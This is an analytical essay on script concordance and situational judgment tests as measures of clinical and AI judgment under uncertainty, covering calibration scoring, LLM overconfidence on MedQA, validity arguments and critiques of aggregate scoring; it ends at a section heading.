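# Script concordance and situational judgment tests as measures of AI judgment under uncertainty

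## What a test of judgment under uncertainty has to measure

Script concordance tests and situational judgment tests are exam formats for professional work in which good practitioners often disagree. A script concordance test (SCT) asks how a new piece of information changes the likelihood or merit of a stated hypothesis or option, and examiners score the answers against those of an expert panel. A situational judgment test (SJT) describes a work situation and asks the candidate to choose, rank or rate possible responses. Medical educators developed the SCT for trainees, while employers and professional schools use SJTs to select applicants. Researchers now give both tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people ask them medical and personal questions that have no single correct answer. The two formats may reveal more about a model's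 judgment than an ordinary exam does, depending on what "judgment" covers.

A 43-year-old woman has atypical chest pain. She has no risk factors, and her examination and electrocardiogram are normal. Her doctor orders an exercise stress test, which comes back positive. How likely is she to have cardiac ischemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle), and what should happen next?

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, put this case to 553 primary-care practitioners in the United States, about half of them still in residency. The median estimate was 70%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 50% to 90%. The 202 fully trained physicians disagreed even more, with the middle half of their answers running from 25% to 80%. Published evidence puts the true figure between 2% and 11%, so most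 of the doctors' estimates were far too high. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 family physicians in Istanbul, found the same tendency to overestimate in six other scenarios.

Suppose an exam writer turns the case into a question with one correct answer, asking whether the most appropriate next step is to reassure her, start treatment for ischemia, order a CT scan of her coronary arteries, or repeat the stress test. The scoring key, which sets how much credit each answer earns, gives the mark to the scan. A doctor who puts the probability of ischemia at 8% and a doctor who puts it at 80% might both order the scan and get the mark. Another doctor who also puts it at 8%, but sends her home with instructions to return if the pain changes, gets no credit. The examiner learns which answer each doctor picked but very little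 about why they picked it.

### Four things behind one answer

Judging this case depends partly on knowing how common ischemia is among women like this one and how good the stress test is. Based on the evidence, her probability of ischemia before the test is 1% to 4.4%. A positive result is only 2.0 to 2.7 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it (the test's likelihood ratio), so it is rather weak evidence.

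Knowing those figures is one thing and combining them is another. The change in the probability given to a hypothesis after new evidence is a belief update, and it has a direction and a size. Bayes' rule fixes both:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The median practitioner started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and finished at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Dividing the final odds by the starting odds gives a likelihood ratio of 21, eight to ten times what the evidence supports. Updating correctly from 10% would have given about 18% to 23%, which is still too high but would lead to a very different conversation with the patient.

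In another scenario, the error was mostly in the starting estimate. A 65-year-old man has foul-smelling urine but no urinary symptoms, and then his urine culture comes back positive. The median starting estimate of the probability of a urinary tract infection was 20%, against 0% to 1% in the evidence. After the positive culture, the median estimate was 80%, against at most 8.3% in the evidence. Yet the median likelihood ratio that Morgan and colleagues calculated from the answers was 9.0, exactly the published value. That match holds only for the group as a whole, because residents updated too little and attending physicians too much. An examiner who saw only the final diagnoses would think the same mistake had been made in both scenarios.

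The test also has to measure whether confidence matches outcomes. If a doctor gives many patients a 70% chance of having ischemia, about 70 in 100 of them should turn out to have it. Checking this requires many patients, because any one patient either has ischemia or does not.

Finally, the test has to measure how someone chooses an action given the stakes. In a pneumonia scenario, the practitioners' median estimate after a negative chest X-ray was 50%, and 72.5% of them would still have prescribed antibiotics. That can be reasonable for someone who believes 50%. If treating a sick patient brings a benefit B and treating a healthy one does a harm H, treatment is worthwhile whenever the probability of disease exceeds H / (H + B). With a benefit nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. Two doctors can therefore agree on every probability and act differently, because they weigh B and H differently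 or because their patients do. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends decision curve analysis for outputs that lead straight to a clinical action. This method computes the net benefit of following a model at a range of such thresholds and compares it with that of treating everyone or no one.

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) divide the subject differently in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They use six provisional dimensions, including how well a model follows a record over time and whether its stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They too separate calibrated uncertainty from the choice of diagnosis and plan, and they found no single instrument that covers everything.

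### Scoring a stated probability

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements turn out true. A simple example helps compare two common measures of it. Ten women have positive stress tests, one of them has ischemia, and three advisers each state a probability of ischemia for every woman.

| Adviser | Stated probability of ischemia | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
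|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for all ten | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| B | 10% for all ten | 0.09 | 0 |
| C | 50% for two women, one of them ill; 0% for the other eight | 0.05 | 0 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. Lower scores are better. Adviser A is off by 0.3 once and by 0.7 nine times, so A's score is (0.09 + 9 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.45. To calculate expected calibration error, the examiner sorts the statements into bins by stated confidence (usually ten bins), finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the actual frequency of disease, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of statements in its bin. All of A's statements fall in one bin, where the average stated probability is 0.70 and the actual frequency is 0.10, so A's expected calibration error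 is 0.60.

Advisers B and C both have an expected calibration error of zero, but C is more useful because C has narrowed the worry down to two women. C has better discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that turn out positive. The Brier score reflects this difference because, as McKinney and colleagues note, it combines calibration with discrimination. Expected calibration error does not measure discrimination, so anyone who knows the overall frequency can get a perfect result by repeating that number for every patient.

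The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting one's actual probabilities gives the best expected score. If an adviser believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21. Lower scores are better, and reporting a cautious 50% gives 0.25, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. If the score were instead the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, reporting 70% would give an expected score of 0.42, and reporting 100% would give only 0.30. People or models would learn from a test scored that way to exaggerate their confidence.

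Language models' stated confidence has been a poor guide to whether their answers are right. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) reports tests from 2024 in which nine models answered US medical licensing-exam questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The typical rating was between 90 and 100 for every model. GPT-3.5 typically gave 100 but got only about 60% of the questions right. GPT-4o, the best of the nine, got 89% right with a Brier score of 0.10, about what it would have scored by stating 89% confidence every time. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answer letters better predicted which answers were right.

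Higher accuracy does not reliably bring better calibration. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) estimated a model's confidence from how consistent its answers were when it was asked the same question ten times. On pediatrics questions, DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model (one trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers), was the most accurate at about 89%, but Llama-3.1-70B, at about 85%, was better calibrated. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 answers to science and arithmetic questions and found that confidence stated in words was biased and only weakly related to being right. They also warn against judging by expected calibration error alone. All of these models are well behind the current best, so the size of the problem may have changed,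 but newer models will still need separate tests of accuracy and calibration because the two are mathematically distinct.

### MedQA and the single-answer benchmark

Most published claims about medical AI are based on a simpler kind of test, the single-answer benchmark, in which each question has one answer counted as correct. The best-known medical example is MedQA. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) assembled it from real and mock medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. For the US portion, they deleted one wrong option at random from each question, leaving one right option and three wrong, and set aside 1,273 questions for testing. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

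One sample item describes a 27-year-old man who has pain on urination after unprotected sex on a trip. His urine contains white blood cells, and the culture is negative. The options are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. Although the question asks for the "most likely" cause, the writer has picked details that leave no serious alternative to chlamydia. That is good practice in a licensing exam, where a question with two defensible answers would be unfair to candidates. But as a result, such exams leave out most cases like the woman's chest pain.

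In 2020 the best system that Jin and colleagues tried got 36.7% of the US questions right. Scores in 2026 are close to the ceiling:

- Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen models. The top two, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, tied at 94.7%, against 87% for human experts and a pass mark of 60%.
- Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, measured 96.0% for GPT-5 and 95.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 got 96.6% of the questions it answered, but it declined 17.4% of them, and counting those as wrong brings it down to 79.7%.
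- The public leaderboard Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) had o1, a model from 2024, in first place in April with 96.52%. The next two were within 0.15 points of it. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, because the scores have saturated.

A test this easy for current models is also of little use for measuring their calibration. A model that is right 96% of the time can assign 96% confidence to every answer and have a calibration error near zero, but this would not show how much confidence it assigns in a case on which cardiologists disagree.

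The answer options also help test-takers score well. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld them and asked for a free answer, mean accuracy across twelve models on MedQA and two similar benchmarks fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. They infer that much of the multiple-choice score comes from eliminating options or recognizing the right one. That is probably true in part, but the drop likely overstates the effect. In another MedQA item, a man has what looks like a motor neuron disease, and the test-taker must choose which "of the following" is associated with the cause. The keyed answer is a mutation in one particular gene. Without the options, a test-taker could easily give a different but sound answer, and a grader with only that key would mark it wrong.

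All twelve models failed 107 of the 3,076 questions, and on 94 of those, at least eight models chose the same answer, which the scoring key rejects. Some of these questions had garbled options. Others depended on whether a study with a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". No clinicians reviewed the disputed keys, and models trained on similar data can share a mistake, so the models may be wrong. Still, some of the remaining errors on single-answer benchmarks seem to occur on questions where it was doubtful that there was a single correct answer.

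### Validity as an argument

MedQA may still be a good test of something, but there is a dispute over what we can conclude from a high score. Psychologists call this the question of validity. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity in 1955 for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or depression. Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane widened it to cover validity as a whole. On the modern view, people have to support each interpretation and use of a test's scores with evidence, because no test is valid in itself.

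Testing specialists usually sort validity evidence into five kinds, including content and response process. Content evidence concerns whether the items represent the work in question, and a test of judgment made up only of clear cases would not. Response process evidence concerns how a test taker arrives at an answer, and it can undermine a score even when every answer is right. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for this second kind by showing models only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the hidden question. The strongest models did so for about a quarter of the questions, which hints at memorization, although their accuracy on the remaining questions stayed close to their overall scores.

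Internal structure is how the items relate to one another. If scores on the items meant to test belief updates correlate with fact recall but hardly at all with each other, a single "judgment" score has no clear meaning. Evidence from relations to other measures shows whether the score correlates with what it should, above all performance on real cases. Consequences are the effects of people acting on the score. If hospitals choose models by a test that rewards bold answers, developers have a reason to build models that give them.

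Alaa and colleagues argue that builders of medical benchmarks have mostly skipped this work. Among the 100 most cited papers on medical language models, 60% relied on public benchmarks derived from exams. To show that checking is feasible, they tested MedQA against patient records from a large academic medical center. They matched each question to ten patients whose doctors had recorded the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, in the assessment and plan. They then measured how often a model that got the exam question right also got the matching patients right.

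The figure was 56% for Llama 3 but only 29% for GPT-4. The models also ranked differently on MedQA and the patient records. Llama 3 was sixth of seven models on MedQA, with 54%, but first on the records, with 48%. The model with the top MedQA score, 75%, scored 36% on the records. MedQA also focused more on diagnosis than treatment, and its vignettes contained far fewer medical concepts than real notes, which are full of irrelevant detail.

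The experiment is a proof of concept and has weaknesses. The seven models are old, GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and two patients can share a diagnosis without posing the same problem. Alaa and colleagues say that success on an exam question adds little to a model's overall accuracy on patients, but for several models it added around ten points. These weaknesses don't undermine their general claim, which is only that someone should check whether benchmarks predict performance on real patients. They propose that hospitals test public benchmarks against their own records and report how well each one predicts, without sharing the data. Some critics would replace fixed benchmarks with simulated conversations, but Alaa and colleagues reply that a simulation is also a constructed test and needs the same evidence. Wang, Ma and colleagues, in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, have since turned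 similar concerns into a 46-item checklist for medical benchmarks.

Using medical records to score tests of judgment is also a problem because the "correct" answer in the experiment is whatever the treating doctor wrote down. In the chest-pain survey, 78% of practitioners would have treated the woman for ischemia, so a chart could easily list a disease she very probably does not have, and a model's estimate of 7% would look wrong. Morgan and colleagues could call the doctors' estimates too high only because other researchers had followed enough similar patients to count outcomes. Nobody has counted outcomes for most of the advice people seek, so test makers use a panel of experts instead.

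## The script concordance test in medical training

The script concordance test takes its scoring key from a panel of this kind. Bernard Charlin, a professor of surgery at the University of Montreal, and three colleagues introduced it in 2000 to assess "the reflective clinician", two years after Charlin published a forerunner, the diagnosis script questionnaire. The test consists largely of questions on which experts disagree. Exam writers normally treat such multiple-choice questions as faulty, as Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) point out in *Script Concordance Tests*.

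### Illness scripts

The "script" in the name comes from cognitive psychology. In a 1977 book, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed that people understand events by matching them against stored expectations of how such events usually go. *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a restaurant. Someone who has eaten in many restaurants expects waiters, food and a bill without thinking about it, and would be surprised to see an elephant in the corner.

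*Thirty years of illness scripts* (Custers, 2015) traces the idea's arrival in medicine to attempts to build AI systems for diagnosis. According to *Clinical reasoning in pharmacy*, Feltovich and Barrows introduced the term "illness script" in the 1980s for what a clinician knows about a disease. A script links the conditions that make the disease possible, such as the patient's age, to the fault in the body and the symptoms that follow. Suppose a young woman holding the left side of her head tells her doctor that her headache started slowly. The doctor immediately thinks of the migraine script and expects severe, throbbing pain and sensitivity to light. If the patient turns out to have a fever, which doesn't fit the script, the doctor starts to consider a brain abscess as well.

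Clinicians build their scripts from the patients they have seen. On this theory, experience should improve their reading of new findings, but two good clinicians can still read the same finding differently because they have seen different patients. *The role of illness scripts in the development of medical diagnostic expertise* (Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt, 1998) found some support for the role of experience. People who had seen more patients with a disease mentioned more of its enabling conditions when they described it, and people with more expertise included less of the underlying biology.

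The test also assumes that people with better-developed scripts will interpret new findings more as experienced clinicians do. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2013) call this an inference in *Script Concordance Testing*, guide no. 75 from the medical education association AMEE. The inference is reasonable, but a candidate could also agree with a panel because they had all read the same textbook.

### A complete item

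In one of the guide's sample cases, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after two weeks of vertigo attacks. She feels well between them. Three questions follow the case.

| If you were thinking of | And then you find | This diagnosis becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign paroxysmal positional vertigo (brief spinning spells when the head moves) | Her attacks last 30 minutes | −2 −1 0 +1 +2 |
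| Transient ischemic attacks (short interruptions of the brain's blood supply) | She has a history of hypertension | −2 −1 0 +1 +2 |
| Ménière's syndrome (an inner-ear disorder) | She recently had a skin lesion removed | −2 −1 0 +1 +2 |

An answer of −2 means that the finding rules out the diagnosis or almost does, −1 that the diagnosis is less likely, 0 that it is neither more nor less likely, +1 that it is more likely, and +2 that it is certain or almost certain. A candidate who doesn't know the answer is not supposed to choose 0, because 0 is a judgment that the finding makes no difference. Fournier and colleagues think novices find that judgment hard. The candidate must also treat each question separately, and so should ignore the half-hour attacks in the first question when answering the second.

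The item supplies both the hypothesis and the finding, so an SCT tests only how the candidate interprets a given finding. As Lubarsky and colleagues acknowledge in the guide, it cannot show whether the candidate would have thought of a transient ischemic attack or asked about blood pressure.

The answer scale records the direction of a belief update much better than its size. For the woman with chest pain and a positive stress test, a doctor who went from 10% to 20% would answer +1, and so would one who badly overreacted and went from 10% to 70%. The labels make this worse, because +1 describes a change ("more likely") and +2 describes the resulting probability ("almost certain"). A finding with a likelihood ratio below 4 can raise the probability of a diagnosis from 90% to 97%, which might justify a +2, while a much stronger finding, with a likelihood ratio of 20, raises it from 1% to only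 17%, which is a +1.

Fournier and colleagues suggest different labels for diagnosis questions, running from "very unlikely" to "very likely". All of them except +1 ("more likely") describe how likely the diagnosis is after the new finding. This makes 0 ambiguous, because its label is "neither likely nor unlikely", but the instructions to question writers define it as meaning that the finding has no effect. If a diagnosis was already very likely and the new finding is irrelevant, a careful candidate could defend either 0 or +2.

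Other questions are about tests and treatments, with scales that run from "contraindicated" to "indicated" or from useless to useful. In one of Fournier and colleagues' examples, an elderly patient with slightly impaired kidneys may have a clot in the lungs. A CT scan could find the clot, but the contrast dye could damage the kidneys. The candidate's single answer combines an estimate of how likely a clot is with a view of how bad each outcome would be, and the examiner cannot separate the two.

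### Writing the questions and choosing the panel

Lubarsky and colleagues advise test makers to start with a blueprint of the symptoms, diseases, decisions and care settings that the test should cover. Two clinicians then write the cases. In Fournier and colleagues' experience, larger groups lose time arguing about wording. Each writer recalls a recent patient whose situation allowed at least two reasonable diagnoses or plans. The case doesn't have to be rare or complicated. The writer lists the options worth considering, then the findings that would help decide between them and some that would make little difference. The writer then combines the options and findings into questions.

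Several rules keep the format from giving away answers or confusing candidates. Writers should spread the expected answers over the whole scale, since candidates will notice if most are −1 or +1. Two questions in a row should not concern the same option, or candidates may add the findings together. Writers should also start a new case instead of following one patient from diagnosis to treatment, so that the answers don't depend on each other.

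The guide recommends about 25 cases with three questions each, which candidates can finish in 60 to 90 minutes. The test needs many cases because how well a candidate does on one clinical problem poorly predicts how well they do on another. Asking only one question per case would allow more cases, but candidates find it exhausting to take in a new patient for every question.

Two or three outside clinicians should review the draft. Aldekhayel, ALselaim and colleagues (2012), in *Constructing a question bank based on script concordance approach*, tried to make this review more systematic for a plastic surgery test. Their writers produced 52 cases with 158 questions, and five experienced surgeons in Saudi Arabia and Canada rated every case for relevance, cultural sensitivity, structure, clarity and the plausibility of its options. Only 27 cases with 83 questions met the cutoffs. The surgeons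 hardly agreed on which cases were good, and correlations between pairs of reviewers ranged from −0.22 to +0.38. On average, the Saudi reviewers rated the clarity of the English at 91% and the Canadian reviewers rated it at 73.5%. Because the reviewers agreed so little, another five surgeons might well have kept different cases.

The members of the reference panel then take the test alone, anonymously and under the same conditions as the candidates. For an exam with serious consequences, Fournier and colleagues recommend at least 15 members and see little benefit in more than 20. Scores become less reliable with fewer than ten. Deciding who belongs on the panel is harder, because medical educators have no agreed definition of an expert. Fournier and colleagues prefer clinicians with broad experience to specialists in a narrow part of the field, since the aim is to compare trainees with the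 profession they hope to join. They leave open whether gynecologists or family doctors should set the scoring key when family doctors take a test on gynecology.

Test makers remove weak questions after seeing the panel's answers. If the whole panel agrees, the question works like an ordinary multiple-choice question, and if the answers scatter evenly over the scale, the question is probably too ambiguous. On the best questions, the answers cluster around one option, with some spread. Fournier and colleagues would still keep a few questions on which everyone agrees, to cover well-established knowledge.

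Test makers also use the candidates' answers to check each question. They calculate how strongly its score correlates with the score on the whole test, and consider dropping it if the correlation is below 0.05. Published tests have lost up to a quarter of their questions this way, so the guide advises writing 90 to 120 at the start. *FonoTCS*, a test for speech-language pathology, shrank from 120 questions to 88.

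In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues started with 30 questions each on lung, urological and breast cancer, then pruned five, five and ten of them, respectively. The finished test therefore covered breast cancer less thoroughly than planned. They also used the same participants to choose the questions and to measure the test's reliability, which makes the test look somewhat more reliable than it would in a new group.

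### Aggregate scoring

Aggregate scoring gives each answer credit in proportion to the number of panel members who chose it:

credit = number of panel members who chose the answer ÷ number who chose the most common answer

Suppose 15 panel members answer the question about transient ischemic attacks and hypertension. Nine choose +1, three choose 0, two choose +2 and one chooses −1.

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
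|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Calculation | 0/9 | 1/9 | 3/9 | 9/9 | 2/9 |
| Credit | 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.22 |

The examiner adds up a candidate's credits, divides by the number of questions and multiplies by 100. The result looks like a percentage of correct answers, but it means something quite different. If we draw one of the 15 panel members at random, that person's expected credit is

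(1 × 0.11 + 3 × 0.33 + 9 × 1 + 2 × 0.22) / 15 ≈ 0.70

Someone who picks one of the five answers at random can expect a credit of (0 + 0.11 + 0.33 + 1 + 0.22) / 5 ≈ 0.33. On a test of questions like this one, a typical expert would score about 70 and a guesser about 33. The 70 is slightly too high because each panel member's own vote helped to set the key. Leaving out each member's own vote when scoring that member lowers the expected credit to about 0.66. Scoring 100 requires giving the most common answer every time, and Lambert and colleagues note that even panel members never do this.

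These reference points also depend on how much the panel disagrees. If all 15 members chose +1, an expert would expect to score 1 and a guesser 0.20. If three members chose each of the five answers, every answer would earn full credit, which is a good reason to delete the question. A raw score of 60 can therefore be respectable on one test and poor on another.

Charlin, Gagnon and colleagues (2010), in *Assessment in the Context of Uncertainty Using the Script Concordance Test*, suggest reporting scores on a scale where the panel has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 5:

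reported score = 80 + 5 × (raw score − panel mean) / panel standard deviation

In the radiation oncology study, the specialist panel averaged 76.7, with a standard deviation of 6.1. On the new scale, the average medical student's raw score of 51.6 becomes about 60, and the average resident's 71.2 becomes about 75.5. One common proposal sets the pass mark two standard deviations below the panel mean, which is always 70 on this scale. Lubarsky and colleagues concede that this pass mark isn't tied to any definition of competence. They describe an alternative based on a hypothetical borderline candidate who can rule out every answer that no panel member chose and guesses among the rest. In the worked example, that candidate would score about 0.42 on average.

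Some test makers don't divide by the number of panelists who chose the most common answer. Roberti, Roberti and colleagues (2016), in *Script concordance test in medical schools in Brazil*, scored each answer by the share of a ten-member panel that chose it, so an answer that six professors chose was worth 0.6. The best possible total on their 50 questions was 27 points, so on average 5.4 of the ten professors chose the most common answer. Under the usual formula, every question is worth up to one point, however much the panel disagrees.

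Neither formula uses the patient's true diagnosis. The guide illustrates its scoring with invented answers to the first vertigo question, in which eight of 15 panel members choose +1, five choose +2 and two choose 0. Attacks of benign positional vertigo usually last less than a minute, so attacks of half an hour should count against the diagnosis. A candidate who answered −1 for that reason would get no credit, because no panel member chose that answer.

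### Reliability

A test is reliable if it ranks people consistently. SCT researchers usually measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who do well on some questions also tend to do well on the others. For a test of k questions,

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the question scores / variance of the total scores)

In 2011 Lubarsky, Charlin and three other researchers reviewed the published validity evidence for SCTs. Later test makers have taken a target of 0.70 to 0.90 from that review. *Assessing decision-making skills with the Script Concordance Test (SCT)*, which covers neurology and emergency medicine, reports 0.85 with a panel of 15.

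Other results are much lower. Nseir, Elkalioubie and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students*, added short SCTs to the cardiology and gynecology exams in Lille, France. Meurant, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Pain Management in Older Adults*, tested anesthesiologists before and after an hour of teaching.

| Study | Test takers | Questions | Panel members | Cronbach's alpha |
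|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and colleagues | Students, residents and specialists | 70 | 42 | 0.90 |
| Roberti and colleagues | Students in years 1 to 5 | 50 | 10 | 0.64 |
| Meurant and colleagues | 17 anesthesiologists | 20 | 13 | 0.54 before teaching, 0.70 after |
| Nseir and colleagues | 521 fourth-year students | 18 | 12 in cardiology, 10 in gynecology | 0.31 |

Length explains much of the difference, but not all of it. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how a test's reliability changes when it gains or loses questions of the same quality. By that formula, the Lille test would have reached about 0.65 with the recommended 75 questions, but the radiation oncology test would still have had an alpha of about 0.70 if Lambert and colleagues had cut it to 18 questions.

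The mix of people tested probably matters too. It is much harder to consistently rank students who are all in the same year, as exam boards usually have to, than a group that ranges from students to specialists. The Lille students also knew that the SCT wouldn't count toward their grade, and some may not have tried very hard.

A high alpha shows that the questions have something in common, but not what it is. It could be clinical judgment, but general medical knowledge or a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale would also raise alpha.

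### Scores at different levels of training

The most consistent evidence for the SCT is that scores rise with training, as the 2011 review also concluded. In Lambert and colleagues' study, the 69 students averaged 51.6, the 37 residents 71.2 and the 42 specialists 76.7. Junior residents averaged 68.9 and senior residents 76.5, almost the same as the specialists. One student, who had done elective rotations in both radiation oncology and medical oncology, scored 74.9, far above the other students.

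Specialists score higher partly because their own answers set the key. The differences between students and residents, and between junior and senior residents, are better evidence because none of these students or residents sat on the panel.

Roberti and colleagues gave a 50-question test to 159 volunteers from the first five years of a Brazilian medical school. From first year to fifth, the average scores were 49.6%, 53.2%, 60.4%, 66.5% and 63.2% of the maximum. Students in the two preclinical years averaged 51.6%, and those in the three clinical years averaged 63.4%. Scores differed significantly between years on only 20 questions.

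Random guessing on this test would earn an average of 10 of the 27 available points, or 37%. The first-years, who had never worked with patients, scored 49.6%, about 13 percentage points above guessing, and the fourth-years scored about 30 points above it. There were also problems with the panel. Cardiologists and kidney specialists answered questions outside their own fields, and on five questions the ten professors' answers covered every point on the scale.

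We would expect more experienced people to score higher on the SCT whether it measures judgment or knowledge, because residents know more than students and would beat them on an ordinary exam too. Meurant and colleagues' results make the knowledge explanation hard to dismiss. Their anesthesiologists, who all had at least six years' experience of prescribing painkillers, averaged only 45.8 on a test about pain in older patients. A month after a 60-minute session with a geriatrician and a pharmacist, they averaged 59.5 on the same questions.

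That gain of almost 14 points is larger than the gap between the preclinical and clinical students in Brazil, although the two tests are not directly comparable. There was no control group, and taking the same test twice may have raised scores. Even if the teaching caused the gain, an hour of it seems unlikely to have greatly changed how experienced doctors reason under uncertainty. They more likely learned some facts about drugs in older people, and perhaps what geriatricians tend to recommend, since 13 geriatricians had set the answer key.

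### Correlations with other examinations

Comparing SCT scores with other measures is one way to separate judgment from knowledge. If the test works as its designers intended, its scores should correlate somewhat with knowledge exam scores and more strongly with performance with real patients.

The Lille study is the largest such comparison here, with 519 students in cardiology and 521 in gynecology. Each subject had three SCT cases with three questions each, alongside two clinical cases with eight to ten short-answer questions. In cardiology, 91% of the students who passed the short-answer exam and 91% of those who failed it scored at least 10 out of 20 on the SCT. In gynecology, the figures were 65% and 59%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nseir and colleagues concluded that schools should not use the SCT to grade students at this stage. Their comparison is rather crude,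 however, because a score of 10 has no special meaning on an SCT and nearly everyone in cardiology reached it.

Nseir and colleagues also report significant correlations between the two kinds of exam, with squared correlations of 0.57 for cardiology (p = 0.047) and 0.92 for gynecology (p = 0.004), but these numbers cannot all be right. In groups of more than 500 students, those p-values correspond to correlations of only about 0.09 and 0.13. Measurement error also limits how strongly two sets of scores can correlate, and with reliabilities of 0.31 and 0.92, the expected ceiling is √(0.31 × 0.92), or about 0.53, which is 0.29 when squared. If the p-values are correct, scores on the SCT and the short-answer exam were almost uncorrelated.

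Nseir and colleagues summarize smaller studies with conflicting results. One found a significant correlation between SCT scores and scores on a test of factual knowledge among 104 students. Another, with 43 students, residents and doctors, found almost no correlation between scores on an SCT and on detailed multiple-choice questions about emergency medicine. A Quebec study followed 24 students from the end of their clerkships to the end of residency and found that early SCT scores correlated with later results on short-answer clinical problems. A useful test should predict later performance in this way, but a sample of 24 is too small to settle whether the SCT does.

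*Evaluating clinical reasoning in first year DPT students* reports no significant correlation between doctor of physical therapy students' SCT scores and any academic record. SCT scores correlated at −0.05 with grade point average and 0.02 with a practical exam in which students work through staged clinical tasks. Those two measures correlated at 0.48 with each other. The SCT's alpha was 0.74, so its scores were not just noise.

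Supporters of the SCT can argue that a low correlation with grades is a strength, because a test that reproduced the grades would be redundant. That argument is weaker for the practical exam, which should require some of the same judgment. The most encouraging result comes from a 2012 study in which William Kelly and two colleagues gave 120 students on an internal medicine rotation a 20-question SCT and a 20-question multiple-choice exam. The SCT correlated better with the students' clinical performance, although it was initially less reliable.

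Researchers have done less to find out how candidates arrive at their answers. The 2011 review found little evidence on these response processes, and some later studies have made the question less clear. For example, *Assessing decision-making skills with the Script Concordance Test (SCT)* counts the experts' higher scores as response process evidence, but a higher score does not show whether an expert or a student weighed the new finding, recalled a fact or guessed what the panel would say.

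## Challenges to script concordance scores

In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) reviewed the published studies, reanalyzed the scores from one 40-question test, and concluded that they could not recommend aggregate scoring. They disagreed with some reviewers who thought the SCT would soon be ready for high-stakes exams. They argued that the scoring key can contradict itself, that researchers had not checked how much of the panel's disagreement is error, and that candidates can raise their scores by avoiding the ends of the answer scale.

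### Credit for contradictory answers

*Examination of the Aggregate Scoring Method in a Judgment Concordance Test* (Deschênes, Dionne et al., 2023) gives an example with ten panel members. Seven think that a new finding makes a hypothesis much weaker, and one member each chooses "weakened," "unchanged" and "strengthened." Aggregate scoring gives each of those three answers 1/7 of a point, or 0.14. A candidate who answers "strengthened" therefore gets the same credit as one who answers "weakened," although eight of the ten experts think the finding weakens the hypothesis.

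If all ten experts choose "strengthened," then "extremely strengthened" and "extremely weakened" both score zero, even though the first is a near miss and the second gets the direction wrong. Bland, Kreiter and Gordon raised this objection in 2005.

When experts contradict each other about whether a finding makes a diagnosis more or less likely, some of them are wrong. The finding can't do both, because its likelihood ratio in a given group of patients is above 1, below 1 or exactly 1, even if the experts don't know which. Experts can reasonably disagree about treatment, though, because they may weigh the possible harms differently.

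Three supporters of the SCT replied the same year in *Scoring the Script Concordance Test: not a black and white issue* (Lubarsky, Gagnon and Charlin, 2013). *Exploring the Validity of Script Concordance Testing* (Wan, 2020) summarizes the supporters' argument that some variation in the panel's answers helps the test distinguish strong candidates from weak ones and allows for different ways of thinking about a patient. This is a reasonable defense of partial credit in general, but it doesn't answer the logical objection, because a key can separate candidates well and still reward some mistakes. Lineberry and colleagues responded in a 2014 letter, *Script concordance tests: strong inferences about examinees require stronger evidence*.

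Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, supports accepting any answer that a clinician could defend, but the scoring key is based on how many experts chose each answer, and nobody asks them to defend their choices. Custers calls this a milder version of the *ad populum* fallacy, the inference that something is true because many people believe it. The scoring may also be unfair, since a student can lose most of a point for giving the same answer as a qualified specialist. Custers would keep the SCT for practice and classroom competitions, but would not use it to grade anyone.

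Wan's medical school, the University of Notre Dame Australia, uses the SCT for grading. It tries to avoid the worst contradictions by checking the panel's answers to each question. Examiners discard or rewrite a question if the panel splits between the two ends of the scale, if its answers spread evenly, or if one member is far from everyone else. They discard or rewrite 20% to 30% of the questions each year. Experts mostly agree on the remaining questions, which makes the scoring key more defensible but the test more like the multiple-choice exam it was meant to supplement.

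### Error on the panel

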